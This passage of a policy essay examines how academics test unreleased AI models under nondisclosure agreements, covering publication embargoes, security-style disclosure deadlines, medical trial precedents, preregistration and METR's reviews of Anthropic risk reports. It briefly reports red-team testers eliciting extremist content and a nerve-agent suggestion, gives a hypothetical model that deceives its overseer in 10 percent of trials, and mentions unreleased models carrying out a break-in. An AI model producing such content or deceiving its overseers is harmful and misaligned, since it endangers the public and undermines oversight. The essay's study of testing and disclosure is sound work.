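|---|---|---|
| Author | Knows exactly what the experiment did and found | Needs publications and may have no training in assessing risk |
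| Developer | Knows the model, its safeguards and how people misuse it | Would suffer from bad publicity |
| University committee | Does not profit from the model | May lack biosecurity expertise and move slowly |
| Government body | May have specialist staff and secret intelligence about threats | Serves one country and may face political pressure |

Authors are the natural choice to decide whether to publish low-risk work, and they already make most of these decisions. Their judgement is less reliable when the hazards are serious. Bostrom thought scholars were very likely to overrate the value of their own fields. If society decided to restrain some kinds of research, he wanted less prejudiced outsiders to take part in the choice. A biologist who has spent months on a test will want to publish it, and may not know what a terrorist group finds difficult.

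The developer has valuable knowledge, particularly about whether a weakness still exists and when it can be fixed, so it should give evidence about the danger. But it should not have the final word, because its own product is being tested. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and a company preparing for a launch has such an interest.

A university committee is more independent, but few universities have a suitable one. The committees that approve research on people exist to protect the participants. According to Partnership on AI, universities generally had no other process for reviewing the risks of research. A new committee would need members who understand both biology and AI and can meet within days.

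Governments have the most experience with dangerous knowledge, though their record is mixed. In the United States, some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists. Biology has a less restrictive model in the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse. The board recommended redactions to research on avian flu, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript. Partnership on AI noted that this reversal left it unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice. A national board also has little influence over researchers in other countries.

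Navaie proposes combining some of these deciders in a small committee for each case. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. For findings that a developer will use to justify releasing a model, there would have to be a standing body with regular members and minutes. The committee would work as follows:

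1. It describes who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. It estimates how likely that is and how much harm would result.
3. It considers whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would be enough.
4. It chooses a level of disclosure.
5. It sets a date or condition for reconsidering.

If any of these steps is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. Publication is the default, the reverse of "born secret". The rule would make it harder for a company to restrict a finding merely because it was embarrassing, since the company would have to name a plausible attacker. The members sign a public record of what kinds of material they withheld. Anyone may challenge the decision, and at least half of the members who hear the challenge must be new.

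The proposal sets no deadline for a decision, and a university committee cannot cancel a contract that gives the developer a veto. Signing the record makes members accountable, but it also reveals who has seen the dangerous material, a problem Bostrom calls the "knowing-too-much hazard". Navaie tested the wider code of practice by scoring eight published papers, which gives little evidence of how a committee would handle a frightening transcript a week before a launch.

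For a biology test, the best arrangement is probably a version of Navaie's committee that the university and the developer agree on before the tester sees the model. A government biosecurity specialist could be the outside expert. The developer would explain its concerns but have no vote on which findings are too hazardous to publish, and it could still remove its own trade secrets through an ordinary confidentiality review. If the members could not agree about a passage, they should withhold it until a second group had reviewed it, because publication can't be undone. Meanwhile, the tester would publish the score, the sample size and the baseline, and disclose that something had been left out.

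## What does confidential testing cost an academic career?

Testing a model takes an academic little time if she only answers a developer's questions. The bigger drawback is that the work may never become a paper, and the contract may restrict what she can later write on the same subject. How much this matters depends mainly on how badly she still needs papers.

Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), two Yale researchers and a colleague at eBay, argue in *Position* that an academic's career advancement, grants and reputation depend on publication, so a collaboration that ends without a publishable paper is a failure for the academic. Their main evidence is a single project. In spring 2024 a university team wanted to train an AI negotiator on an online marketplace's records, but lawyers spent months exchanging dozens of drafts before the research could begin. The first draft gave the company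 all results, software and methodologies. That dispute was about a company's data, but an academic testing an unreleased model could lose even more from such a delay, because the testing window might close before anyone signed.

There seems to be no published survey of academics who tested unreleased models, or of those who declined. The closest substitute is Murgia's interviews with GPT-4 testers, who talked about the model and hardly mentioned their careers. All of them had accepted the work, so the interviews can't show how many of their colleagues refused because of the NDA.

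### Students, junior academics and professors

People at every career stage tested GPT-4. Murgia's article lists doctoral researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, an assistant professor (Maarten Sap), an associate professor (Andrew White) and a full professor (José Hernández-Orallo). Nothing in it suggests that testing harmed any of them.

The Oxford student, Paul Röttger, was studying how AI can detect online hate speech. According to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, OpenAI approached him in the autumn before GPT-4's launch. He asked the model for things like a recruitment message for al-Qaeda and a white nationalist's Twitter biography. He reported the harmful answers, then tried again after OpenAI had dealt with them.

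Röttger's testing was close to his research, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted him. For a doctoral student, that closeness is also the main danger. If she tests under terms like OpenAI's, she may later have to show that she had an idea before she saw the model, while a student who never tested can publish the same idea freely. Before signing, she should save dated copies of her questions, drafts and research plans.

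She also needs thesis chapters that examiners can read, and her funding usually ends on a fixed date. Universities such as Stanford refuse secret theses, so it would be unwise to let any chapter depend on a confidential test. A few days of paid testing alongside the thesis is much safer.

Confidential testing can weaken an academic's case for tenure, a permanent post. In the United States, an assistant professor typically has about six years before the university decides whether to grant it. The university asks specialists elsewhere for letters about her work, and they can't assess a report they aren't allowed to read. Someone at the developer could write that her findings were useful, but a letter from a client is weak evidence of scholarship, and the nondisclosure agreement might keep it vague.

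The form of testing matters a great deal for her. A week on an expert panel is negligible over six years. But an independent evaluation could take months to prepare, and if the developer then withheld approval, she might have nothing to show for a sizeable part of her research time.

Tenured professors can treat testing as a public service, much like refereeing. They also risk less by annoying the developer, since they would keep their jobs if they lost access. But their research groups may still suffer if they spend months on work that their students can't join or cite.

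### An acknowledgement is not authorship

OpenAI lists the people and organisations who take part in its red teaming, according to Sherwood News, a business news site. The list shows that a tester took part, but not what they found or whether they were right. An author takes responsibility for particular claims and gets credit when other researchers cite them, but when researchers cite the *GPT-4 System Card*, the credit goes to OpenAI.

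Public recognition can still be valuable. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) publicised White's "privileged access" as a paid tester. Within about a month of the launch, he told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a new nerve agent and, with plug-ins, found somewhere to make it. Most testers will not have such a striking story. Someone who spent 40 hours establishing that a model behaved well has done equally useful work, but newspapers are unlikely to cover it.

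When OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of paid testers, it said that membership would not stop them from publishing their own research, but that testing projects often came with NDAs or could remain confidential "for an indefinite period". It added that it had published many red-teaming findings itself, in system cards and blog posts. A tester's result might therefore appear as one sentence in a system card while the data behind it stayed secret.

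Other people may also publish first, since anyone can test the released version while the tester waits for approval. They are less likely to beat her to results from an early snapshot or a version without safeguards, but those results are the hardest to get permission to publish, so her privileged access may add little to her publication record.

### How quickly a delayed result ages

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measures how old AI models are when researchers publish evaluations of them. It covers 1,845 publication events between 2023 and 28 November 2026, counting a preprint and a later journal version separately. All evaluated general-purpose language models, and most were journal articles about health. Gabashvili gathered them from four earlier reviews and new searches, then counted the days between the release of the newest model each one tested and its publication.

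The median model was 474 days old at publication. Of the 711 publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 690 (97 percent) appeared after that successor's release, compared with 69 percent in 2023. Some of this increase could reflect how Gabashvili found the papers, since nearly all the early ones came from the reviews and nearly all the 2026 ones from searches.

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay:

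| Stage | Median age of newest model, 2023–2026 | 2026 only |
|---|---|---|
| Posting of a preprint | 218 days | 228 days |
| Arrival of a manuscript at a journal | 299 days | 302 days |
| Publication in a journal | 504.5 days | 569 days |

Only 545 articles had usable dates, and their median wait from arrival at the journal to publication was 137 days. Gabashvili found that 494 of them came out after a successor model, and that for 80.6 percent of those 494, the successor was already out when the journal received the article. Much of the delay came before submission, perhaps from ethics approval, experiments, writing or earlier rejections, though the dates don't show which.

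Gabashvili found that preprints covered models 109 days younger than those in newly submitted journal articles (95 percent confidence interval 66 to 152 days), after adjusting for the year and how each paper was found. The preprints and articles were different studies, not two versions of the same ones, so people who post preprints may work faster or choose newer models. In another analysis with more adjustments, the difference between publication types was no longer statistically significant.

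A much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined 40 hand-picked records and found a median model age of 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints. But three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 relied on models that were 455 to 722 days old, so posting a paper quickly does not help much if the experiments are old.

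Medical research has a similar lag. Gabashvili reports that *Publishing at the speed of a moving target* (Kim, Landman and Sundaram, 2026) examined 5,343 medical papers. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 14.2 months at publication, and newer releases were available for 94 percent of the papers. Gabashvili found the same median for the health papers in the larger study.

Scientists are also using each model for a shorter time. Gabashvili cites an analysis by Trišović (2026) of 62 language models and more than 108,000 papers citing them. With each later release year, models reached their peak use in science 27 percent sooner, and their scientific lifespan was 23 percent shorter. A result held back for a year may therefore reach readers after most of them have moved on from the model.

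Prasad, a physician who writes an opinion blog, was too harsh in dismissing a medical AI paper from June 2026 as "already obsolete" because its last tests had taken place in February. A newer model does not make an older finding false, and Gabashvili did not check whether the successors performed better. A score for one model quickly becomes less interesting, but an explanation of why safeguards fail may apply to several generations of models. A tester who expects a long wait should probably look for such an explanation.

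These figures concern published evaluations, mostly of models that anyone could use. They show how quickly a delayed result becomes outdated, but they don't measure what happened to confidential testers or their careers. Gabashvili points out that studying work that never becomes public would need a different sampling method.

Confidential testers start with an advantage because they have data before the model is released. If a chemist tests a model in March, the model is released in April and she submits a paper in June, the model would be about two months old at submission. The median for manuscripts that journals received in 2026 was ten months. Waiting six months for permission would use up about three-quarters of her eight-month lead.

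### What a tester gains

A GPT-4 tester who worked the full 40 hours at about $100 an hour would have earned $4,000, a useful sum for a doctoral student. OpenAI says it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, regardless of their results. It sometimes pays in credits for using its models, which could be worth more than cash to a researcher with a small budget if she can use them for experiments she is free to publish.

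Testers also learn what a model can do before the public does, and some of the GPT-4 group knew months ahead. A researcher who knows this might abandon a project that the new model would make pointless, or see that her field needs a harder test. OpenAI's supplier terms, read literally, could forbid even this planning. No company could easily police what a scientist thinks about, but she would be wise not to start a visibly related project until the model is public.

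The strongest reason to take part may be influence. Röttger could report a harmful answer and then see whether OpenAI had fixed it, whereas someone who publishes a paper about a released model can only hope that the developer reads it. An academic who cares mainly about preventing harm might reasonably prefer a private report that changes the model to a paper that doesn't, but her promotion committee has no easy way to credit her for harm she prevented.

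### Why professional testers have less to lose

Staff at METR and Apollo Research do not need journal articles to show that they have done their jobs, because their employers exist to test models and publish reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for a project inside OpenAI, in which six people will work for four months and publish two reports on their methods, conclusions and limitations. A junior academic who joined such a team would spend most of a semester on two reports that her department might count as service rather than research.

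OpenAI signed its first embedding agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, none of which is a university. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR will also publish the results of its assessments at Anthropic.

Some restrictions would also limit an individual more than an organisation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A large enough testing organisation could send different people to each company, but a professor working alone would have to pick one, which is a problem if her research compares them.

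But professional testers depend more on developers than academics do. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors need good relations with a company to test its future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would put access at risk. A nonprofit that loses access may lose much of its purpose, while a tenured professor still has courses to teach and other research to do. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure but not the pressure to keep its access.

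The people involved in testing also tend to know each other. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research describing a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. They worry that shared friends and ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture". A tenured virologist with no ties to the AI industry would help widen the pool, but a doctoral student in machine learning might not, because her best job offer could come from the company whose model she is testing.

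Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but an evaluator without equity may still hope to be hired there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests addressing this with cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not work for the developer. An established tester with a salary can wait a year without much hardship, but a student about to finish her doctorate would be ruling out a possible employer just as she started looking for a job, in return for a few days' pay and a mention in a system card.

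## Does delaying publication solve the problem?

Delaying publication can satisfy both a developer that needs secrecy and an academic who needs to publish, but only if the contract sets a date when the delay ends, regardless of what happens to the model. Otherwise, publication may have to wait for a product launch or a fix, which the developer controls and may never carry out.

### Four ways to write a delay

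A release embargo ends when the developer releases the model. It protects the launch and stops competitors from learning early what the model can do. If the launch is a few weeks away, the embargo does an academic very little harm.

A fixed review period, such as 30 days, gives the developer time to look for its own secrets in a draft. If the developer doesn't reply in time, the author may publish, which solves a problem that OpenAI's supplier terms leave open.

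A contract can also set a date after which the author may publish regardless of what the developer has done. Lawyers call this a long-stop date. It protects the author against postponed launches and prolonged disputes, and it is the only one of these designs that a doctoral student could safely plan a thesis around. The two-year limit in OpenAI's researcher terms works roughly this way, except for trade secrets.

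Finally, the author can wait until the developer has repaired a flaw. Waiting protects the public from attackers who would copy the finding, so it suits a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. It makes no sense for a finding that the model behaved well, because there is nothing to repair.

### One test with three possible launches

Suppose a university biologist finishes testing a model on 14 March and sends the developer a finished draft the same day. The developer plans to release the model on 1 April. Finishing the draft that quickly is optimistic, and each week she spent writing would push the end of a 30-day review back by a week. The 90-day limit runs from the end of testing. The table gives the first day each contract would let her publish.

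| Contract | Release on 1 April | Release postponed to 1 September | Model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release embargo | 1 April | 1 September | Never |
| 30-day confidentiality review | 13 April | 13 April, minus whatever is still confidential | 13 April, minus whatever is still confidential |
| 90-day limit | 12 June | 12 June | 12 June |
| Prior approval | When the developer agrees | When the developer agrees | When the developer agrees, if ever |
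| Release or 90 days, whichever comes first | 1 April | 12 June | 12 June |

If the model launches on schedule, the release embargo is the best of the four basic designs for her, and the 90-day limit makes her wait ten weeks longer than necessary. If the launch is delayed, the 90-day limit is better for her than the embargo.

The 30-day review looks better in the table than it would be in practice. On 13 April, with the model on sale, the developer would have little confidential information left to remove. But if the model were still private, the developer might remove all her results, because the deadline doesn't narrow the definition of confidential information.

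The combined clause in the last row is the best for an academic, but a developer would object to the 12 June date if its product were still three months from launch. A longer limit might be a fair compromise. Stanford normally allows 90 days. It accepts up to 24 months for clinical trials run at several sites, where a committee decides on joint publications, but only if its researcher is assured of the right to publish without restriction afterwards. A testing contract with a 12-month limit would be slow, but it would guarantee that the biologist could publish by 14 March of the following year.

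Embargoes that last until a model's release delay the most important findings longest, because a developer is most likely to postpone a launch when a test has found something alarming. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay seems to have been short, since the company published Astra's system card on 3 September.

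"Release" can also be hard to define. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, shortly before the launch, OpenAI announced it would offer Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. An academic who had tested those capabilities could have found that the public had "Astra" while her results remained under embargo. A contract could avoid this by defining release as the day any customer outside the company first uses the model.

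### Models that never leave the company

Unreleased models may become more common. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

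Three months later, people were also asking this question about the companies' best models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some people were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

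These were anonymous accounts of a debate, and neither company had announced such a policy. But Anthropic's reply is correct, and it undermines the usual excuse for a release embargo, that the public doesn't need to know about a product it can't use. An unreleased model can still harm people outside the company. As Mills points out, unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

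Under a release embargo, an outside tester could not publish anything about a model that the developer never released. A prior-approval rule would at least allow publication if the developer agreed. Anyone asked to test a model in late 2026 should therefore ask what happens to the results if the company doesn't release it.

### How security researchers use deadlines

People who find software flaws have worked with publication delays for about 30 years. They follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines as telling the public about a flaw only after telling the vendor and giving it enough time to act.

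The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a fix, called a patch. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90 anyway, although it may grant 14 extra days to a vendor that is nearly finished. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the vendor gets 7 days.

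Google's Project Zero will publish an unfixed software vulnerability if the vendor misses the disclosure deadline, even though attackers could use the details. If a vendor could extend the delay by doing nothing, it would have little reason to hurry, and users would stay exposed without knowing it.

Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in other people's software. For flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic may add 14 days if the people responsible for the software are making progress, and it generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

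Anthropic asks for more patience when the flaw is in its own systems. A version of its bug bounty policy, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, supports researchers' right to disclose what they find but asks them to reveal nothing, not even that a flaw exists, until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. The passage sets no deadline for that confirmation. An academic negotiating with Anthropic could reasonably ask for the terms it gives everyone else.

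Even in software, fixing flaws takes longer than reporting them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12 percent. Many of the reports were recent, so the final repair rate may be higher. But the figures suggest that waiting for repairs before publishing could keep thousands of findings secret for a long time, now that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

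### Disclosing flaws in AI models

Several researchers want a similar system for AI. Longpre and colleagues argued for one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), and many of them have since built a reporting tool. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition therefore covers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice as well as one that leaks passwords.

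A comparison of 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems found them inconsistent. Three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from 7 questions to 53. Developers showed little sign of passing reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a researcher who wanted to warn several companies had to fill in a separate form for each.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one report, with only six required answers, and chooses which developers, security agencies and public databases receive it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a related arrangement, in which coordination centres would pass reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of its model "Llama 3.3". The paper also recommends safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith.

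These proposals are most useful after release. A confidential tester could not send a FLARE-AI report to five companies, because her NDA would let her tell only the one whose model she tested. The NDA could make an exception for a neutral coordinator, through whom she could warn other developers about a flaw their models shared without naming the model she tested.

### When is a model's behaviour repaired?

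A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, then rerun the old attack to confirm that it fails. A model's behaviour may have no such repair. Suppose a tester finds that a model deceives its overseer in 10 percent of trials, and the developer retrains it until the rate on her questions falls to 2 percent. The developer might call that a repair, but the tester might answer that 2 percent is still dangerous in a product with millions of users, or that the model has merely learned to handle her questions. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a machine-learning vulnerability is complex to evaluate and that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for it.

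Some findings concern useful skills rather than flaws. A model that is good enough at chemistry to help a poisoner is probably also good enough to help a pharmacist, and the developer may not want to remove the skill. It can then only add safeguards and hope that they hold. A contract that delayed publication until repair would have no clear end in such cases, so it needs a long-stop date even more than a release embargo does.

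The two kinds of researcher also differ in bargaining power. Project Zero can look for flaws in products without signing a confidentiality agreement, so no contract stops it from publishing on day 90. A tester who signs an NDA gives up this power in exchange for access. She can't impose a deadline afterwards, so she has to get one written into the contract before she sees the model.

### The thyroid study of 1990

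Medical researchers have been testing companies' products under contract for much longer than AI researchers have. Their best-known dispute over publication began in 1987, when the makers of Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three competing versions, two of them cheap generics. Both sides expected Synthroid to prove better.

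The contract Dong signed in 1988 barred her from publishing her data "without written consent" from the company. According to *Thyroid Storm*, Rennie's 1997 editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, the university already forbade such clauses. It allowed sponsors 30 days to comment and another 60 if there was a patent to file. But nobody at the university had reviewed the contract, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

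She finished the main study at the end of 1990 and found all four drugs equivalent. The study cost the company $250,000 and involved 22 women, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Her team estimated that switching to the other products could save patients $356 million a year. Boots, which had taken over the original sponsor, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

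*JAMA* accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it on 13 January because a university lawyer had told her that the university would not defend her team if Boots sued. Boots was then trying to sell its drug business, which it did that March for $1.4 billion. In July, company employees published her data without crediting her team and reached the opposite conclusion. The company dropped its opposition to publication in November 1996, after press coverage and pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration, and *JAMA* printed the original paper in April 1997.

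If the contract had followed the university's own rules, Boots could have delayed publication for only about three months after receiving a draft. Instead, the results appeared more than six years after the study ended. Under a fixed deadline, Boots could still have criticised the work, but it would have had to do so in public.

Dong had gone ahead with the paper partly because university lawyers had reassured her that contracts of this kind had never prevented publication. That was true of the sponsors' past behaviour, but the reassurance failed when a sponsor had a great deal of money at stake. METR's experience with OpenAI offers much the same reassurance today, which should worry anyone who relies on a developer's good record.

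### How common were restrictions in medicine?

Dong's case was extreme. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examines what ordinary contracts allowed. It covers the plans for 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003.

Of these plans, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86 percent), the company could block a paper or at least review it. Kasenda and colleagues had to combine those two powers because the wording was too ambiguous to separate them, so the figure doesn't show how many companies could block a paper. They cite a Danish study of 88 trials, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of them.

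Readers seldom learned about these powers. Kasenda and colleagues could see the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the papers (74 percent) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the trial plans for 18 of those contained a restriction.

The study can't show how often companies used their power. Researchers published 61 percent of the trials with restrictions and 72 percent of those without. But only 39 trials had no restrictions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Kasenda and colleagues concluded that some restrictions are justified, for example while a patent is pending, but should be temporary.

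An older survey gives a rough idea of how common deliberate delay is. Of about 2,100 life scientists, nearly 20 percent had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Rennie reports that 28 percent of those scientists, or about 5 percent of everyone surveyed, delayed to slow the spread of undesired results. It was unclear whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

### What trial registration changed

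Medicine's main remedy was to make trials visible before anyone knew the results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. A 2007 US law, together with later regulations, requires the people running certain drug and device trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also post summary results within 12 months of completion, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The results go into a public database, so their release doesn't depend on a journal's interest.

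Two studies compared trials from before and after the law:

| Trials behind US approvals | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and neurological drugs: registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Psychiatric and neurological drugs: results posted | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Heart devices: registered | 24 of 48 (50%) | 115 of 117 (98%) |
| Heart devices: results posted | 7 of 48 (15%) | 98 of 117 (84%) |
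| Heart devices: published in a journal | 28 of 48 (58%) | 100 of 117 (85%) |

The drug figures come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, and the device figures from *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*. In the drug study, 10 of 29 trials with disappointing results went unpublished before the law, compared with none of 6 afterwards.

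Six trials are too few to prove much, and a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of the journals' rule or growing public pressure. Registration also works less well where nobody enforces it. In a broader sample of 243 registered trials, not all of which were covered by the law, only 73 had posted results, according to *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*. Still, the changes are large and in the direction reformers wanted.

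### Could testers register AI tests in advance?

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences don't require researchers to register studies in advance, and argues that they should require it so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation invented afterwards.

Researchers can register a study before the model they will test exists. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried a study on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their methods and a rule for choosing future models, then ran the study on six models that companies released later. This prevented "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. The six models were public, but a confidential tester could write a plan in the same way.

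*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) answers two objections. The first is that AI experiments cost too little to be worth registering. The paper argues that their low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can run hundreds of versions and report the best. The second objection is that people can run an experiment before registering it. The paper proposes making researchers disclose their trial runs, which relies on their honesty. Confidential testing has an advantage because a tester can't run anything on a private model before the developer gives her access. If she registers her plan before then, the developer's records can help show that she hadn't already run the experiment.

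The plan doesn't have to be public at once. For full credit under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues require a report to state whether the evaluators registered in advance how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. A procedure for confidential tests could borrow from the security world:

1. Before getting access, the tester gives an outside body her questions, her scoring rules and the result that she would consider dangerous.
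2. The outside body publishes a hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can practically work back from the code to the plan, but any later change to the plan would produce a different code.
3. Soon after the test, the outside body announces that it took place, naming the developer and the type of risk.
4. By a fixed date, the tester posts the plan and a summary of the results, whether or not there is a paper.

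Parts of this already exist for software flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of 7,349 hashes for flaws it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic records the dates itself, so an outside body should keep them when the test is of Anthropic's models. In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would try publicly naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025).

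A developer might object that the announcement would reveal an unreleased model. The outside body could leave out the model's name, or delay the announcement until the release or the long-stop date. Testers would also need to be able to change the plan when something broke, as often happens in a ten-day test, and to record the changes. Open-ended probing by experts is harder to register because its purpose is to find what nobody predicted. An expert could register only the subject and the number of hours she planned to spend.

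Registration could not have released Dong from her contract, but doctors would have known that a comparison of four thyroid drugs had ended in 1990, and could have asked every year where the results were. Registering tests of AI models would likewise let the public see that a result was missing, even if the developer could veto publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an exit clause that lets a developer suppress adverse findings and disclose only that a review took place. With a registered plan, the public would also know what the reviewers had set out to measure.

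Making registration compulsory would be harder than it was in medicine. Journals could refuse unregistered papers, but that would mainly put pressure on academics, because AI companies can sell a model without publishing in a journal. Drug companies post their results partly because US law requires it. To get AI developers to do the same, a government would probably have to require them to register important safety tests, including tests of models they don't release, and post the results by a fixed date.

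## Can independent summary reports take the place of papers?

A summary report gives an assessor's conclusions and some of the evidence, but leaves out whatever the developer insists on keeping confidential. The public can learn things about unreleased models from these reports that academic papers rarely include, because the assessor has seen documents and data that a company would not let a journal print. But a report is a poor substitute for a paper when its conclusion depends on the missing evidence, because other researchers can't check that conclusion.

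METR has published most of the best examples of independent summary reports. They range from reviews in which Anthropic redacted nothing to a November 2026 assessment from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Who writes the report and who can change it

Outsiders' findings usually reach the public in one of these forms:

| Form | Who writes it | Who approves it | What readers don't see |
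|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph in a system card | The developer | The developer | Anything the developer prefers not to print |
| Review of a developer's risk report | An outside assessor, responding to the developer's argument | The developer can redact it and has often held a veto | Secret passages of the risk report and most of the private correspondence |
| Independent public report | An outside assessor, making its own case | The developer decides which of its non-public facts may appear | Facts that the developer refuses to release |

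A system card gives readers the least protection, because the developer controls every word. Developers may also want outside help but not a published outside report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise. An assessor could provide all three in a private memo.

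A risk report is a longer document in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is low. An assessor who reviews one can compare the argument with evidence the public hasn't seen, but doesn't choose the question. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The nearest equivalent for another company is METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, so most experience with such reviews comes from METR's work with Anthropic.

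### What a reviewer found in a survey of 16 people

METR's May 2026 review shows what an outsider with access can catch. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

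Anthropic showed METR the questions and described how it had followed up the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey:

- Five of the 16 employees had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five for clarification, but not to the people whose answers implied less risk.
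- One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16.
- The lowest probability that anyone could choose was "<50% chance".
- The survey referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

The answer options weakened Anthropic's argument the most. Suppose every employee thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could do the job. They would all have ticked the same box as someone who put the chance at one in a thousand, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The published sentence supports the claim that few of these employees considered replacement likely, but not that the risk was very low. A reader would need the questionnaire to see why.

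METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the evidence it published did not establish this.

The review also improved the public record without disclosing the raw survey. METR published one version that criticised the report as it stood and another that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The process took nine weeks from the day Anthropic shared its supplementary evidence.

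Anthropic had a general veto over this review and the right to redact it, and it used neither. It also let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, which protected readers to some extent because people would have asked questions if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### A true statement that misled

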